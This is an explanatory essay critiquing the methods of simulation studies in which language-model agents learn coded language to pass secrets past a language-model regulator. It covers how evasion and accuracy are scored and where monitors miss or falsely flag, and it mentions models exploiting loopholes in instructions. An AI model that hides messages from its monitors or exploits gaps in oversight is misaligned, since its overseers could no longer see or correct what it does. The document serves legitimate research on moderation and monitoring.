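# Measuring whether language-model agents can evade a regulator and still convey information accurately in simulated dialogues

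## The simulated dialogues and the three questions they are meant to answer

Coded language is wording that its intended audience understands but outsiders may not. People use it when someone with power over them is also reading. In the nineteenth century, the Russian satirist Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin called his own variety "Aesopian language", after Aesop's fables, because allegory let him mock the state despite the tsar's censors. Social media platforms now screen posts automatically and may remove a post, or show it to fewer people, if it breaks a rule or appears to, so many users reword their posts to avoid this.

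Since 2024, Jinyu Cai of Waseda University and several colleagues have simulated this contest using language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models play every role. Some must pass each other a piece of information, while another monitors the conversation and steps in when it breaks a rule. An experiment of this kind has to establish both whether a message got past the monitor and whether the intended recipient could still understand it.

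### Coded language on moderated platforms

The online habit is called algospeak, a blend of "algorithm" and "speak". Klug, Steen and Yurechko, in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, define it as intentionally altering or substituting words in online content, such as writing "le$bean" for "lesbian". Calhoun and Fawcett (2023), in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, describe TikTok creators who also play with sound, word structure, meaning and gesture. They trace the habit to moderation that most affects talk by and about marginalised people, and they compare the effect of algospeak to that of an avoidance register, a way of speaking that people adopt where the ordinary words are taboo.

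These users are partly guessing at what to avoid. According to *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), a BBC report that the Kenyan newspaper The Star republished, a user whose post does poorly cannot tell whether an algorithm penalized it or it was simply a bad video. People therefore reword their posts based on lists of banned terms that may not exist, and some avoid a subject altogether.

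Chinese-language video is a harder case because platform moderation and state censorship overlap there. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, examined more than 200,000 film-recap videos from 96 YouTube channels, most of them also prominent on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Zhao extracted the captions the makers had fixed into the picture, used AI to find altered words, and ran two commercial sensitivity detectors over the text to infer which policies the makers had in mind. Videos with embedded advertising had fewer alterations overall, but more on a few topics that carry explicit warnings. This may be because altered words put viewers off, so makers with an advertiser to please save them for topics they know are risky. Zhao attributes the practice of altering words in part to a lack of trust between users and platforms, and argues that it reinforces restrictive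 norms even as it evades them.

Extremists use the same devices. *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (VOX-Pol, 2025), by Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe, describes far-right TikTok accounts that use emojis, numbers and symbols to escape moderation and to mark who belongs to the group. An experiment on evasion is therefore relevant to censors, to the people they censor, and to moderators with good reason to remove a post.

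Rewording also has drawbacks for the person who does it. The creators whom Klug and colleagues interviewed found that algospeak helped them escape penalties but often made it harder to produce good content. The audience can also misunderstand a word strange enough to pass a filter. The actress Julia Fox once replied unsympathetically to a TikTok post about "mascara", unaware that the word stood for something much more serious, and later apologised.

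### How a simulated dialogue runs

Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation*, hoped that simulating how people evade regulation would help uphold free speech and prevent crime on social media. Their simulation has two kinds of agent, participants and a regulator, each of which is a language model with a role, a task and some memory. The participants must convey or infer a piece of information, the target information, by talking to each other. The regulator, which Cai and colleagues call the supervisory agent, reads the dialogue and flags whatever breaks its rule.

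A dialogue proceeds in turns. In one turn each participant sends one message, and the regulator then checks the conversation. If the regulator finds a violation, it stops the dialogue and returns the offending text with a reason. Otherwise the next turn begins, up to a fixed limit. One whole dialogue, whether it stopped early or ran its full length, is a round. A round that ran its full length leads to an interview, in which each participant states what it has inferred, and the researchers compare the answer with the truth. (One of the three scenarios departs from this pattern.)

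The regulator works in two stages, modeled on platforms that combine keyword lists with human review. A keyword filter screens the messages, and a more discerning language model then judges every message that contains no banned word. This makes the regulator stricter than a platform like TikTok, where human moderators mostly look at posts that automated screening has already marked as suspect.

The regulator is also at a disadvantage because its language model receives only the current round's dialogue and the rule to apply, while the participants know that a secret is being passed and what kind of secret it is. Cai and colleagues defend this setup by arguing that real moderation tends to judge specific content directly, with little regard to long context. That is a fair description of bulk screening, but it fits less well where a platform follows up users' complaints or looks into an account's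 history. A moderator who knew what the participants were doing might be harder to evade.

Between rounds, the participants' model reviews the flagged passages and writes advice on avoiding flags. After a completed round, it reviews the dialogue and writes advice on conveying the information. A planning step then combines both sets of advice into a plan for the next dialogue, using the advice on avoiding flags as the baseline.

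A simulated participant receives the passage that failed and the reason. Human users seldom get so much help, and those in the BBC's report could only guess. On the other hand, Cai and colleagues give their participants no code to start from, while a human community may have built up its vocabulary over years. The simulated setting is therefore closer to two strangers who must improvise while being monitored than to a subculture with its own slang.

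### The three research questions

Cai and colleagues set out to answer three questions with this apparatus. In plain words:

1. Can the agents change their language so as to get round the regulator?
2. While they avoid the regulator, how effectively and accurately do they convey information?
3. What patterns does the change follow, which strategies do the agents use, and what can an observer learn from them?

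The original question about evasion uses the word "evolve", so a high success rate alone would not answer it. A pair of participants could pass every check from the first round without evolving at all. An answer therefore needs a comparison between early and late rounds, and some reason to think that the feedback caused the difference.

The question about accuracy includes the condition "while avoiding oversight". Taken literally, this limits the question to dialogues that the regulator let pass, since an interrupted dialogue never reaches an interview. Whoever computes an average must still decide how to count interrupted dialogues, and that decision can change the result considerably.

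Measuring evasion or accuracy alone is not worth much, because either is easy to achieve without the other. Two participants could evade the regulator by discussing the weather, or convey the secret with perfect accuracy by writing it out in full. Cai and colleagues built the planning step because advice on avoiding the regulator may conflict with advice on conveying information. The experiment is interesting because of the narrow range of messages that are plain enough for the partner to understand but obscure enough to get past the regulator.

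To answer the question about strategies, researchers have to read the dialogues and sort them into categories such as metaphor or indirect description, because counts of flags or correct guesses don't show which strategies the agents used. The answer therefore depends on the categories and on the people or models doing the sorting.

### Three scenarios and their rules

The 2024 scenarios range from an abstract puzzle to a live political dispute. In the number game, two participants each hold a number from 1 to 100. Each must convey its number without mentioning it directly and work out the other's from the conversation. The regulator's rule forbids all content related to numbers. A dialogue has four turns, and the interview replaces a fifth. In the experiment Cai and colleagues report, one participant held 58 and the other 32.

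This game is well suited to measurement because the target is a single number that the researchers know in advance, and they can tell how far off a wrong guess is. If the target is 58, for example, 55 is a better guess than 12. The rule is vaguer. A remark about a pair of shoes might or might not count as "related to numbers", so much depends on how the regulator's model interprets the prohibition each time.

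Cai and colleagues had meant to simulate drug trafficking, but the usage policies of the GPT models prevented this, so they chose the illegal sale of animals as a milder alternative. A random draw determines whether the buyer wants a parrot, a lizard or a cat. The buyer has to communicate this to the seller, who has to reply with the time, the place and the people involved in the deal, which vary with the animal. The regulator must prevent any dialogue related to pet trading. Interviews with the buyer and seller afterwards establish which of the four items (animal, time, place and people) were successfully communicated.

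A score that adds up the four items ignores two differences between them. A receiver who understood none of the buyer's messages could still guess the right animal one time in three, but a time or place is much harder to guess. The items also differ in risk. The rule prohibits talk of trading pets, and mentioning a time or place does not in itself break it, so the buyer carries most of the risk and the seller rather little, as Cai and colleagues point out.

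In the remaining scenario, four participants in a forum discuss a plan to release water from a nuclear disaster into the sea. The water is first treated with the Advanced Liquid Processing System (ALPS), which removes most of the radioactive substances. The International Atomic Energy Agency has endorsed the plan, but some countries oppose it. Each participant receives a stance in advance and has to argue for it while avoiding sensitive subjects related to environmental pollution and politics.

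The forum has different rules. When the regulator flags a post, it removes the post from the public record, and the discussion continues until the participants have reached ten replies. GPT-4 and several of the researchers then read the record, decide what stance each participant took, and compare it with the stance that participant was assigned. The participants do not interview each other.

That last change affects what counts as success. In the number game and the pet trade, a message succeeds if the partner, who knows the game, understands it, whereas in the forum it succeeds if someone outside the conversation can understand it. If GPT-4 and a few researchers can recover a stance from the public record, the regulator's model might in principle have recovered it too, so participants in the forum can succeed only by staying within the letter of the rule or because the regulator fails to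 notice. In the other two scenarios, participants might also succeed through an understanding that no outsider shares. "Conveying information" therefore has a different meaning in the forum, and its results do not belong on the same scale as those from the other two scenarios.

### The redesign of 2025

A year later, the group rebuilt the experiment in *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (Cai, Ishimizu and colleagues, 2025). They kept the division into participants and regulator but dropped the forum. They replaced the number game with a password game, in which the target information is four digits. This allows 10,000 combinations instead of 100, so guessing the whole secret by chance is a hundred times less likely. They also kept the pet trade in a revised form. The feedback between rounds now uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps the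 better candidates from a pool, recombines them and varies them. The 2025 paper's research questions differ from those of 2024, but its experiments are just as relevant to evasion and accuracy.

The newer design also defines its units more precisely. A round has at most five turns, and a trial is one independent run of the simulation, made up of 50 rounds. Participants carry some memory from round to round within a trial, but none from one trial to the next. Cai and colleagues ran 15 trials.

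Repeating the trial is useful because language models choose their words partly at random, so a phrase that happens to work in the eighth round of one trial may never occur in another. Each round also builds on the one before it, so the 50 rounds of a trial are not independent evidence. Fifteen trials contain 750 rounds, but the effective sample size for testing whether participants improve with experience is much closer to 15.

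The 2025 study uses four models as participants and always uses gpt-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, as the regulator. The 2024 study was similar, with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as the participants and GPT-3.5 as the regulator. Keeping the regulator fixed within each study makes the participant models easier to compare, since they all face the same opponent. But the GPT-4 participants in 2024 faced a regulator weaker than themselves, and neither study tested how the same participants would have fared against a stronger one.

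The prompts of the 2025 study are in Simplified Chinese, whereas the sample dialogues in the 2024 paper are in English. The language affects which means of evasion are available. Mandarin has many words that differ only in tone, and Chinese internet users have long used such near-homophones in place of sensitive terms. Using Chinese brings the simulation closer to the setting that Zhao studied. But the 2025 study also has new games, new models and a new feedback method, so a change in scores from 2024 to 2025 would have no single explanation.

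OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022, GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024. The models in the 2025 study belong to GPT-4o's generation, and several generations have followed. Both studies are therefore out of date as evidence of what language models can do, and a current model might play these games quite differently as either participant or regulator.

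## What counts as evading the regulator

Cai and colleagues judge evasion mainly by how long a dialogue lasts before the regulator stops it. This is easy to count, but it doesn't show what the participants did. A dialogue can run its full length because they outwitted the regulator or because they said nothing it should have caught.

### Four kinds of unflagged dialogue

An unflagged dialogue may be any of the following:

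- Compliance. The participants obeyed the rule. In the pet trade, for instance, a seller can name a time and a place without mentioning animals or sales.
- Irrelevance. The participants said nothing that bears on the target information, as when two agents who hold secret numbers spend four turns admiring a sunset.
- A miss. The participants broke the rule and the regulator failed to flag it.
- A loophole. The participants kept to the wording of the rule and still did what its author wanted to prevent.

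Language models can recognise the kind of loophole familiar from law. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, give the example of an apartment owner who forbids shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor with bare, filthy feet follows the wording of the rule but defeats its purpose, while a visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the wording without dirtying the floor. In the first of their five experiments, 115 people and four language models judged cases of this kind, and both wording and purpose affected the verdicts of the people and of every model. The same held for new cases that were not online when the models' training data ended.

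A regulator built on a language model is therefore unlikely to judge by wording alone. However, Nunes and colleagues used cases that state the purpose of the rule, while the regulator in the simulations receives only the rule and the dialogue. It can probably infer why a platform would forbid pet sales, but the purpose of a ban on numbers is much harder to infer.

Some researchers also require intent. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) reserves the term "loophole behavior" for deliberately misunderstanding an ambiguous instruction to suit one's own goals, and reports that models with competing objectives do this with users' requests. In the simulations, intent is clear because participants are instructed to get past the regulator. But a participant trying to evade the regulator can still produce a lawful sentence, or one that conveys no information, so we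 can't use its instructions to determine which of the four kinds of dialogue it produced.

### A seesaw under a ban on numbers

In a sample dialogue from the 2024 number game, the participant holding 58 compares its situation to a seesaw balanced in mid-air, which hints at a number near the middle of the range. Cai and colleagues present this as successful evasion of the regulator, whose rule prohibits "all content related to numbers".

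On a broad reading of the rule, the seesaw is a violation that the regulator missed, because it stands for a number and is therefore related to numbers. But on that reading, any message that helps the partner find the number also breaks the rule. By definition, no message could then both follow the rule and succeed, so there could be no loopholes.

Suppose instead that the rule covers only numerals, number words and arithmetic, and that its purpose is to stop people passing numbers to each other. The seesaw then looks like a loophole, except that the participant describes it as "suspended between two realms of equal weight", and "two" is a number word. A regulator applying the rule literally should have flagged the sentence for that word, even though it has nothing to do with the secret.

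The partner's reply is even harder to classify. The partner, whose number is 32, writes about standing on the edge of a mountain, which Cai and colleagues take as a hint that the number is not in the middle. But the partner also mentions a "delicate balance", which if anything suggests the middle, and a reader who didn't know the answer might reasonably call the reply irrelevant. One short exchange may therefore contain a loophole, a miss and a remark that conveys nothing, and counting unflagged turns doesn't distinguish them.

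The participants also have a narrower rule than the one the regulator enforces, since they need only avoid mentioning the number directly. A participant can therefore follow its instructions fully and still break the regulator's rule.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a model applying ambiguous criteria must choose one interpretation of them. The regulator's choice may vary. In the 2025 study, Cai and colleagues set the regulator's temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.3 and the participants' to 1. The lower setting reduces the variation in the regulator's verdicts but doesn't eliminate it.

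A usable definition of evasion must fix how the rule is interpreted before the experiment starts, preferably with examples of what the rule covers. Strictly, evasion is a completed round that contains a violation under that interpretation, and the evasion rate is the share of rule-breaking dialogues that the regulator misses. Loopholes should be counted separately, because a more perceptive regulator would reduce misses, but closing a loophole requires a better rule, or at least one that states its purpose. Compliant and irrelevant dialogues are not evasion, though both raise the completion rate.

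### What the two studies counted

Neither study sorts its dialogues in this way, so their results describe survival under the regulator.

In the 2024 number game, both models' dialogues grew longer over successive rounds. On smoothed curves, GPT-4's dialogues were as long by round 7 as GPT-3.5's were by round 17, and GPT-4 progressed more steadily after that. In the pet trade, GPT-4 avoided the regulator fairly reliably after about 10 rounds, and GPT-3.5 after about 25. Cai and colleagues conclude that advances in model design significantly improve agents' ability to evade regulation.

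In the forum, a flag removes a post without ending the discussion. Cai and colleagues count the attempts that participants need to reach ten replies, so a lower count is better. In the first round, GPT-4 needed 27 attempts and GPT-3.5 needed 102. After ten rounds, the averages were 11.68 for GPT-4 and 26.68 for GPT-3.5.

If each attempt is one post and every failed attempt is a removal, the regulator accepted 37% of GPT-4's posts at first and 86% later. GPT-3.5's acceptance rate rose from 10% to 37%, roughly where GPT-4 had started.

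Much of this improvement may not be evasion. According to Cai and colleagues, the GPT-3.5 participants never developed coded language in the forum. They kept writing literally and only avoided direct references to the treated water, yet their attempts fell by about three-quarters. That drop could reflect compliance, or simply saying less. One of the GPT-4 example posts praises progress and learning from history, which almost any moderator would allow.

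In their 2025 study, Cai and colleagues report the total number of turns for four participant models (OpenAI's GPT-4o and gpt-4o-mini, DeepSeek V2 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Alibaba's qwen-turbo). The totals range from 50.5 to 136.2. The paper doesn't define what each total covers, but it is probably an average per trial, since the totals have decimals. A trial has 50 rounds of at most five turns each, so the maximum would be 250.

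On that reading, GPT-4o's 84.2 turns in the password game average about 1.7 per round, and its 136.2 turns in the pet trade average about 2.7. The typical dialogue therefore ended well before its fifth turn, even with the best model.

### From turns to completed rounds

The average number of turns per round does not show how many rounds the participants completed. For example, participants who complete 10 of 50 rounds (20%), at five turns each, and fail the other 40 with no turns counted average one turn per round. Participants who fail all 50 rounds after one turn have the same average.

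A simple model gives a rough estimate. Suppose that a dialogue has the same chance *p* of passing the regulator's check at every turn. The expected number of turns passed in a round is then

*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + *p*⁴ + *p*⁵,

and the chance of completing all five is *p*⁵. To produce GPT-4o's 1.7 turns per round in the password game, *p* must be about 0.66, which means that about 12% of rounds reached the end. In the pet trade *p* is about 0.80 and the completion rate about 34%. The same calculation for all four models gives:

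| Participant model | Password game: total turns | Implied completion rate | Pet trade: total turns | Implied completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 12% | 136.2 | 34% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 75.5 | 10% | 74.4 | 9% |
| DeepSeek V2 | 59.7 | 5% | 65.2 | 7% |
| qwen-turbo | 50.8 | about 3.5% | 50.5 | about 3.5% |

These estimates assume that the totals are averages per trial, that they exclude the turn in which the regulator raised its flag, and that *p* is constant.

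The last assumption is certainly false, because the curves rise and fall over the 50 rounds. If *p* were 0.50 in the first half of a trial and 0.76 in the second, GPT-4o would have the same password total but would have completed about 15% of its rounds. Without any assumption about *p*, the totals show only that GPT-4o completed at most 34% of its rounds in the password game and at most 54% in the pet trade.

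The assumption about whether the flagged turn counts matters more. Cai and colleagues define the measure as the number of turns completed before an interruption. Since the regulator checks a turn after both participants have spoken, the program could easily have counted the flagged turn as completed. Every round would then contribute at least one turn, and the lowest possible total would be 50. The totals for qwen-turbo, 50.8 and 50.5, are so close to 50 that the program may have counted this way. If so, the regulator stopped nearly all of qwen-turbo's dialogues at the first check, and GPT-4o's completion rates drop to about 1% and 16%.

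Some evidence counts against this alternative. Cai and colleagues drew 20 successful GPT-4o dialogues from the password game for human reviewers to rate, but 1% of the 750 rounds in 15 trials would yield only eight or nine successes. More rounds could have succeeded if *p* varied a lot between them, so this evidence isn't decisive. The published totals leave GPT-4o's completion rate in the password game uncertain by a factor of about ten. Reporting the rate itself would have removed this uncertainty.

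The comparison between scenarios is also weaker evidence than it looks for Cai and colleagues' argument that the pet trade offers participants more material for indirect expression. Only GPT-4o lasted much longer in the pet trade than in the password game. DeepSeek V2 lasted a few turns longer, and the other two models did very slightly worse.

The models' ranking also changed over time. Most models reached a local peak around the 20th round of the password game, then declined and recovered. DeepSeek V2 had the most turns at that peak but fell well behind by the 50th round. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did no formal hypothesis tests, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

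### Misses and false alarms

The regulator is a measuring instrument, and it can make errors. It can miss a violation, which makes the dialogue longer, or raise a false alarm by flagging a dialogue that breaks no rule, which makes the dialogue shorter.

Even a modest rate of false alarms can stop many innocent dialogues. If the regulator wrongly flags an innocent turn 10% of the time, an innocent dialogue passes five independent checks with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the regulator stops about 41% of innocent dialogues.

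Real errors are rarely independent. *FLAME* (2025), a paper on moderating conversations with chatbots, uses the same formula to estimate that a 1% false-alarm rate per message affects 4.9% of five-message chats. But in deployment, the rate per chat was only about 1.8 times the rate per message, which the paper attributes to a strong bias towards safe use. In the 2024 simulation, the regulator receives the dialogue history at each check, so it rereads passages it has already let through, and its verdicts are probably correlated too. With a 10% false-alarm rate per check, the share of innocent dialogues stopped would lie between 10%, if the verdicts were perfectly correlated, and 41%, if they were independent.

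Neither simulation study reports a false-alarm rate, and results from ordinary moderation may not apply to them. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 language models as moderators and found that most were accurate on harmless content, often scoring above 0.93. Even a 7% false-alarm rate would stop about 30% of innocent dialogues over five independent checks. The models did worse when a rule departed from common safety norms. Under the rules for shopping reviews, 72% of GPT-4.1's flags were correct, compared with 51% under the rules for an esports chat, which permit most insults. A total ban on numbers is even further from the norms a model would have learned in safety training.

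The two error rates determine what a given pass rate means. Let *v* be the share of turns that break the rule, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of turns that the regulator flags is then

*r* = *v*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *v*)*f*, which gives *v* = (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

GPT-4o's estimated pass rate in the password game is 66%, so *r* is 0.34. Two regulators with different error rates could both produce this pass rate while letting through different numbers of violations. If a regulator misses 20% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of innocent turns, about 34% of turns must have broken the rule, and about 7 in every 100 turns were violations that got through. If it misses 60% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of innocent turns, about 84% of turns must have broken the rule, and about 51 in every 100 were violations that got through, roughly seven times as many.

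### Innocent control dialogues

The simplest way to measure the regulator's false alarms is to have it check dialogues in which the same models play the same roles for the same number of turns, but have no secret to pass on. In the pet trade scenario, they might instead discuss an animal they already own, or buy a painting. If GPT-4o's conversations without a secret also passed only 66% of checks under the ban on numbers, its score in the password game would not be evidence of evasion.

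Controls would have to run for all 50 rounds, with the same feedback after each flag. When the regulator flags an innocent remark, the participants learn from the feedback to avoid such remarks. Their dialogues would then grow longer even if no violations got through. This could account for some of the rise in both studies' curves. Only improvement beyond that of the controls suggests that the participants are learning to evade.

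The controls should also resemble the real dialogues. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that a detector with a threshold set on one collection of conversations flagged all 120 ordinary chats from another source. Versions with thresholds set on different data flagged between none and 20% of ordinary chats. Using brisk customer-service exchanges as controls would reveal little about how the regulator treats the florid prose of the number game.

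### Human checks

Misses are harder to measure than false alarms because someone has to decide which of the unflagged dialogues broke the rule. People would need to label a random sample of flagged and unflagged dialogues without seeing the regulator's verdicts. (Whether an outside reader can recover the secret is a separate test.)

In the 2025 study, 40 human reviewers rated only successful GPT-4o dialogues, 20 from each scenario, and knew that the conversations came from a moderated setting. One of their five scales measured how effectively a dialogue avoided regulation. They also scored subtlety, but did not decide whether a dialogue broke the rule. Because they saw no flagged dialogues, their ratings contain no information about false alarms.

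On average, the reviewers rated the password dialogues as better at avoiding regulation than the pet dialogues, although GPT-4o lasted much longer in the pet trade. Cai and colleagues suggest that the euphemisms for pets seemed forced. The ban on numbers may also make the regulator flag a lot of innocent talk, which would shorten the password dialogues however subtle they were. A harsher regulator could also raise the average rating, because only the subtlest password dialogues would survive to be rated. False-alarm rates for both games would help to decide between these explanations.

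Human labels need care when the rule is vague, because more than one label can be correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines this kind of task. It reports that the usual ways of validating a judge model (a language model that grades or classifies text) selected one that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several correct answers. Reviewers of the seesaw dialogue should therefore be able to mark it as forbidden on the broad reading of the rule and permitted on the narrow one.

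A panel of other models is a poor substitute for human judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judge models with human labels on 6,642 outputs from adversarial tests and found that the models performed close to chance. On some kinds of request, the judge models agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Another judge model had already marked all those outputs as harmful, so the sample is harder than average and the result is probably too pessimistic about judge models in general. But participants who keep rewriting their messages to get past a model are also likely to produce hard cases.

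### Correcting the score

Researchers who have human labels for part of the data can correct the regulator's raw score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It is the equation for *v* above in different notation. People label a calibration set, researchers use it to estimate the judge's two error rates, and the formula converts the raw score into an estimate of the true one. The confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both the test data and the labels.

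Lee and colleagues found that the correction sometimes gives a less precise answer than applying the same number of human labels directly to the test data. On a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, direct labelling was better for all seven judge models they examined. On an easier benchmark, the correction was better with one of the judges. The 2025 simulation produced only 750 rounds for each model in each scenario, so labelling a few hundred dialogues by hand might well be the better choice there.

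The method also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the calibration set and in the rest of the data. But the participants revise their strategies after every flag to make the regulator miss more, so a miss rate estimated from first-round labels would tend to be too low for the fiftieth round. The calibration set should include early and late rounds, and the researchers should estimate the error rates separately for each. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related approach that builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can allow them to vary between regions of the output.

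Comparing participant models is riskier than scoring one of them. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judge models grade the biology answers of Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw scores put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened this apparent gap to 22 points with one judge and 33 with the other.

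This happened because the judges were much worse at grading Gemma than Qwen. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by Youden's J, which equals 1 − *m* − *f* in the notation above. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. One judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Since the correction divides by J, a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. A method with separate labels for each model did put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, which is far too much. Fiedler advises reporting the error rates for every model compared and weakening the claim when J is low or differs between models.

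This matters for the ranking of the four participants in 2025. The regulator, gpt-4o-mini, comes from OpenAI, and so do the two models with the highest totals in both games. They may be better at evasion, but the regulator may also be more likely to pass prose that resembles its own, which would explain part of their lead. This remains a guess because the study has no error rates for the individual models, but repeating the games with a regulator from another company would test it.

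### Regulators of different strength

The weakness of the fixed regulators is a more obvious problem. GPT-4 in 2024 and GPT-4o in 2025 faced regulators weaker than themselves, while GPT-3.5 and gpt-4o-mini faced regulators of equal strength. The results therefore cannot show whether stronger models are better at evasion or weak models are poor at regulating stronger ones.

The two conclusions lead to different predictions. If participants gain more from extra ability than regulators do, stronger models will keep evading even when the regulator improves at the same pace. If the advantage depends on the gap in strength, it should disappear as soon as the regulator catches up. To test these predictions, researchers would have to pair every participant model with several regulators, some weaker and some stronger than the participants.

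Completion rates alone are not enough to compare regulators, because a regulator that flags everything misses no violations and makes every participant seem unable to evade it. Regulators should instead be compared on how many violations they miss at the same false-alarm rate, measured on the innocent controls.

A judge's strictness depends on how many rules it sees, as well as on the choice of model. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six judge models assess 500 exchanges between users and chatbots against 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's published guidelines. The judges saw each rule on its own and then, separately, the whole list. For most rules the verdicts changed significantly, and judges were nearly always more lenient when they saw the full list. In one exchange, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin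 was generally considered safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. A judge found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it saw all 57 rules.

The regulators in the simulations enforce a single rule, so they are probably stricter than the same models would be if they enforced a platform's full policy. A participant that fails against them might succeed on a platform that uses the same model. Liao and colleagues also found that having a judge go through every rule in turn does not reliably improve its consistency. Three of the six models became more consistent and two became less so.

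Asking the regulator to reason before it decides also has mixed effects. Cai and colleagues use step-by-step reasoning, hoping to get more reliable verdicts. When Dong and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of a later DeepSeek model, it applied changed rules somewhat better but became worse at finding all the violations in a text. With reasoning on, GLM-4.5 got slightly worse at both. A study that varies the regulator should therefore vary both its instructions and its model.

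### Regulators that adapt

The regulator in these simulations stays fixed while the participants learn from every flag. It applies the same rule with the same instructions at round 50 as at round 1, and it has no record of the phrases that got past it. Real platforms update their word lists and retrain their filters. If the evasion rate rises against a fixed regulator, that may only show that the participants have found the gaps in what one particular model flags.

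One remedy is to train the participants against one regulator and then test them against a second, without any further feedback. If their completion rate stayed high, and controls showed that the second regulator was no more lenient, their way of speaking would be harder to detect in general. A sharp drop would mean that they had learned the quirks of the first regulator.

The other remedy is to update the regulator too. After each round, people could identify the violations it missed, and the researchers could add them to its instructions as examples. This may not help much. In Dong and colleagues' study, two worked examples raised six models' average score for applying changed rules by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Retraining the regulator might help more but would also be more expensive.

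An adapting regulator also needs fresh control dialogues in every round. The easiest way for it to catch more metaphors is to flag all of them, including those of people describing the moon. The participants' completion rate would then fall, which might look like better regulation unless someone also measured how many innocent conversations the regulator had stopped.

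## What counts as conveying information accurately

A correct answer in the interview doesn't prove that the participants communicated. The receiver may have guessed, or remembered the secret from an earlier round. Under a generous scoring rule, even a poor guess gets most of the marks.

### Units and scores

Transmission accuracy is the share of the target information that the receiver states correctly. What counts as a share depends on the game.

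In the 2024 number game, the unit is the whole number, and a near miss earns partial credit. Cai and colleagues describe the score as the degree of precision between the guessed value and the true value, but give no exact formula. The simplest candidate is

accuracy = 1 − |*g* − *t*| / 100,

where *g* is the guess and *t* the target. A guess of 50 for a target of 32 then scores 0.82. Dividing the error by the target instead of by the range would also measure precision, but the same guess would score only 0.44. Readers can therefore compare the published curves with each other, but they can't work out where a pure guesser would have landed on them.

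The 2025 password game measures accuracy as the number of correct digits divided by four. A near miss on a digit earns no credit, which suits a password, but a receiver with three of the four digits can't open anything. A receiver that gets each digit right 70% of the time, independently of the others, averages 70% accuracy but has the complete password in only 24% of interviews.

In the pet-trade scenario, the unit of accuracy is a field, such as the animal or the place. The 2024 version has four fields, one from the buyer and three from the seller. In the 2025 version, each sender must convey two fields, each with three possible values.

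The information scored in the forum is each participant's stance on the water release. GPT-4 and several of the researchers judge that stance, so the score depends on them as well as on the participants. Cai and colleagues don't report whether the judges knew the assigned stances or how they settled disagreements. A judge who knows that a participant was assigned to oppose the plan will find opposition in its posts more easily. GPT-4 also judged posts that GPT-4 had written, and it may read its own hints better than GPT-3.5's.

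### The reported results

In the number game, accuracy rose over the rounds with both models, and Cai and colleagues found GPT-4 markedly more precise than GPT-3.5. Participants consistently guessed the number 58 more accurately than 32. In the pet trade, GPT-4 performed about as well by the 10th round as GPT-3.5 did by the 25th. GPT-4 also did better in the forum, but Cai and colleagues saw substantial room for improvement in both models there. They conclude that agents can learn to convey information more precisely but remain far from the best possible accuracy, especially in abstract scenarios.

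Accuracy also rose over the rounds in the 2025 study, but it stayed low in the password game.

These curves partly reflect evasion because the 2024 study scores a flagged round as zero. Even for completed rounds, the figures need to be compared with a chance baseline, the accuracy a receiver would reach by guessing without reading any message.

### Guessing without a message

A receiver in the number game that ignores the conversation and always answers 50 will miss 58 by 8 and 32 by 18. On the simple formula above, it scores 0.92 and 0.82. Cai and colleagues attribute the better results for 58 to its position near the midpoint, which they think makes it easier to express and to guess. But the receiver that always answers 50 also does better on 58, even when no information has been conveyed.

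It may also explain how the gap developed. A flagged round scores zero on both numbers, so a gap can appear only in completed rounds, and the average gap widens as more rounds reach the interview. Cai and colleagues saw it widen after the 25th round. They also describe it as pronounced in the early stages, which this explanation doesn't cover.

The sample dialogue with the seesaw and the mountain shows that a closeness score depends little on the messages. A partner who understands the seesaw perfectly will answer something like 50, as would one who ignored it. The participant holding 32 hints that its number is not in the middle, which could even make the receiver's guess worse. A receiver who believes the hint might choose between 25 and 75 at random, for an average error of 25, whereas ignoring it and answering 50 would give an error of only 18.

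The two secrets also make it easier for a receiver to score well without using the dialogue. Always answering 50 scores an average of 0.87 on this pair, compared with 0.75 on numbers drawn at random from the whole range.

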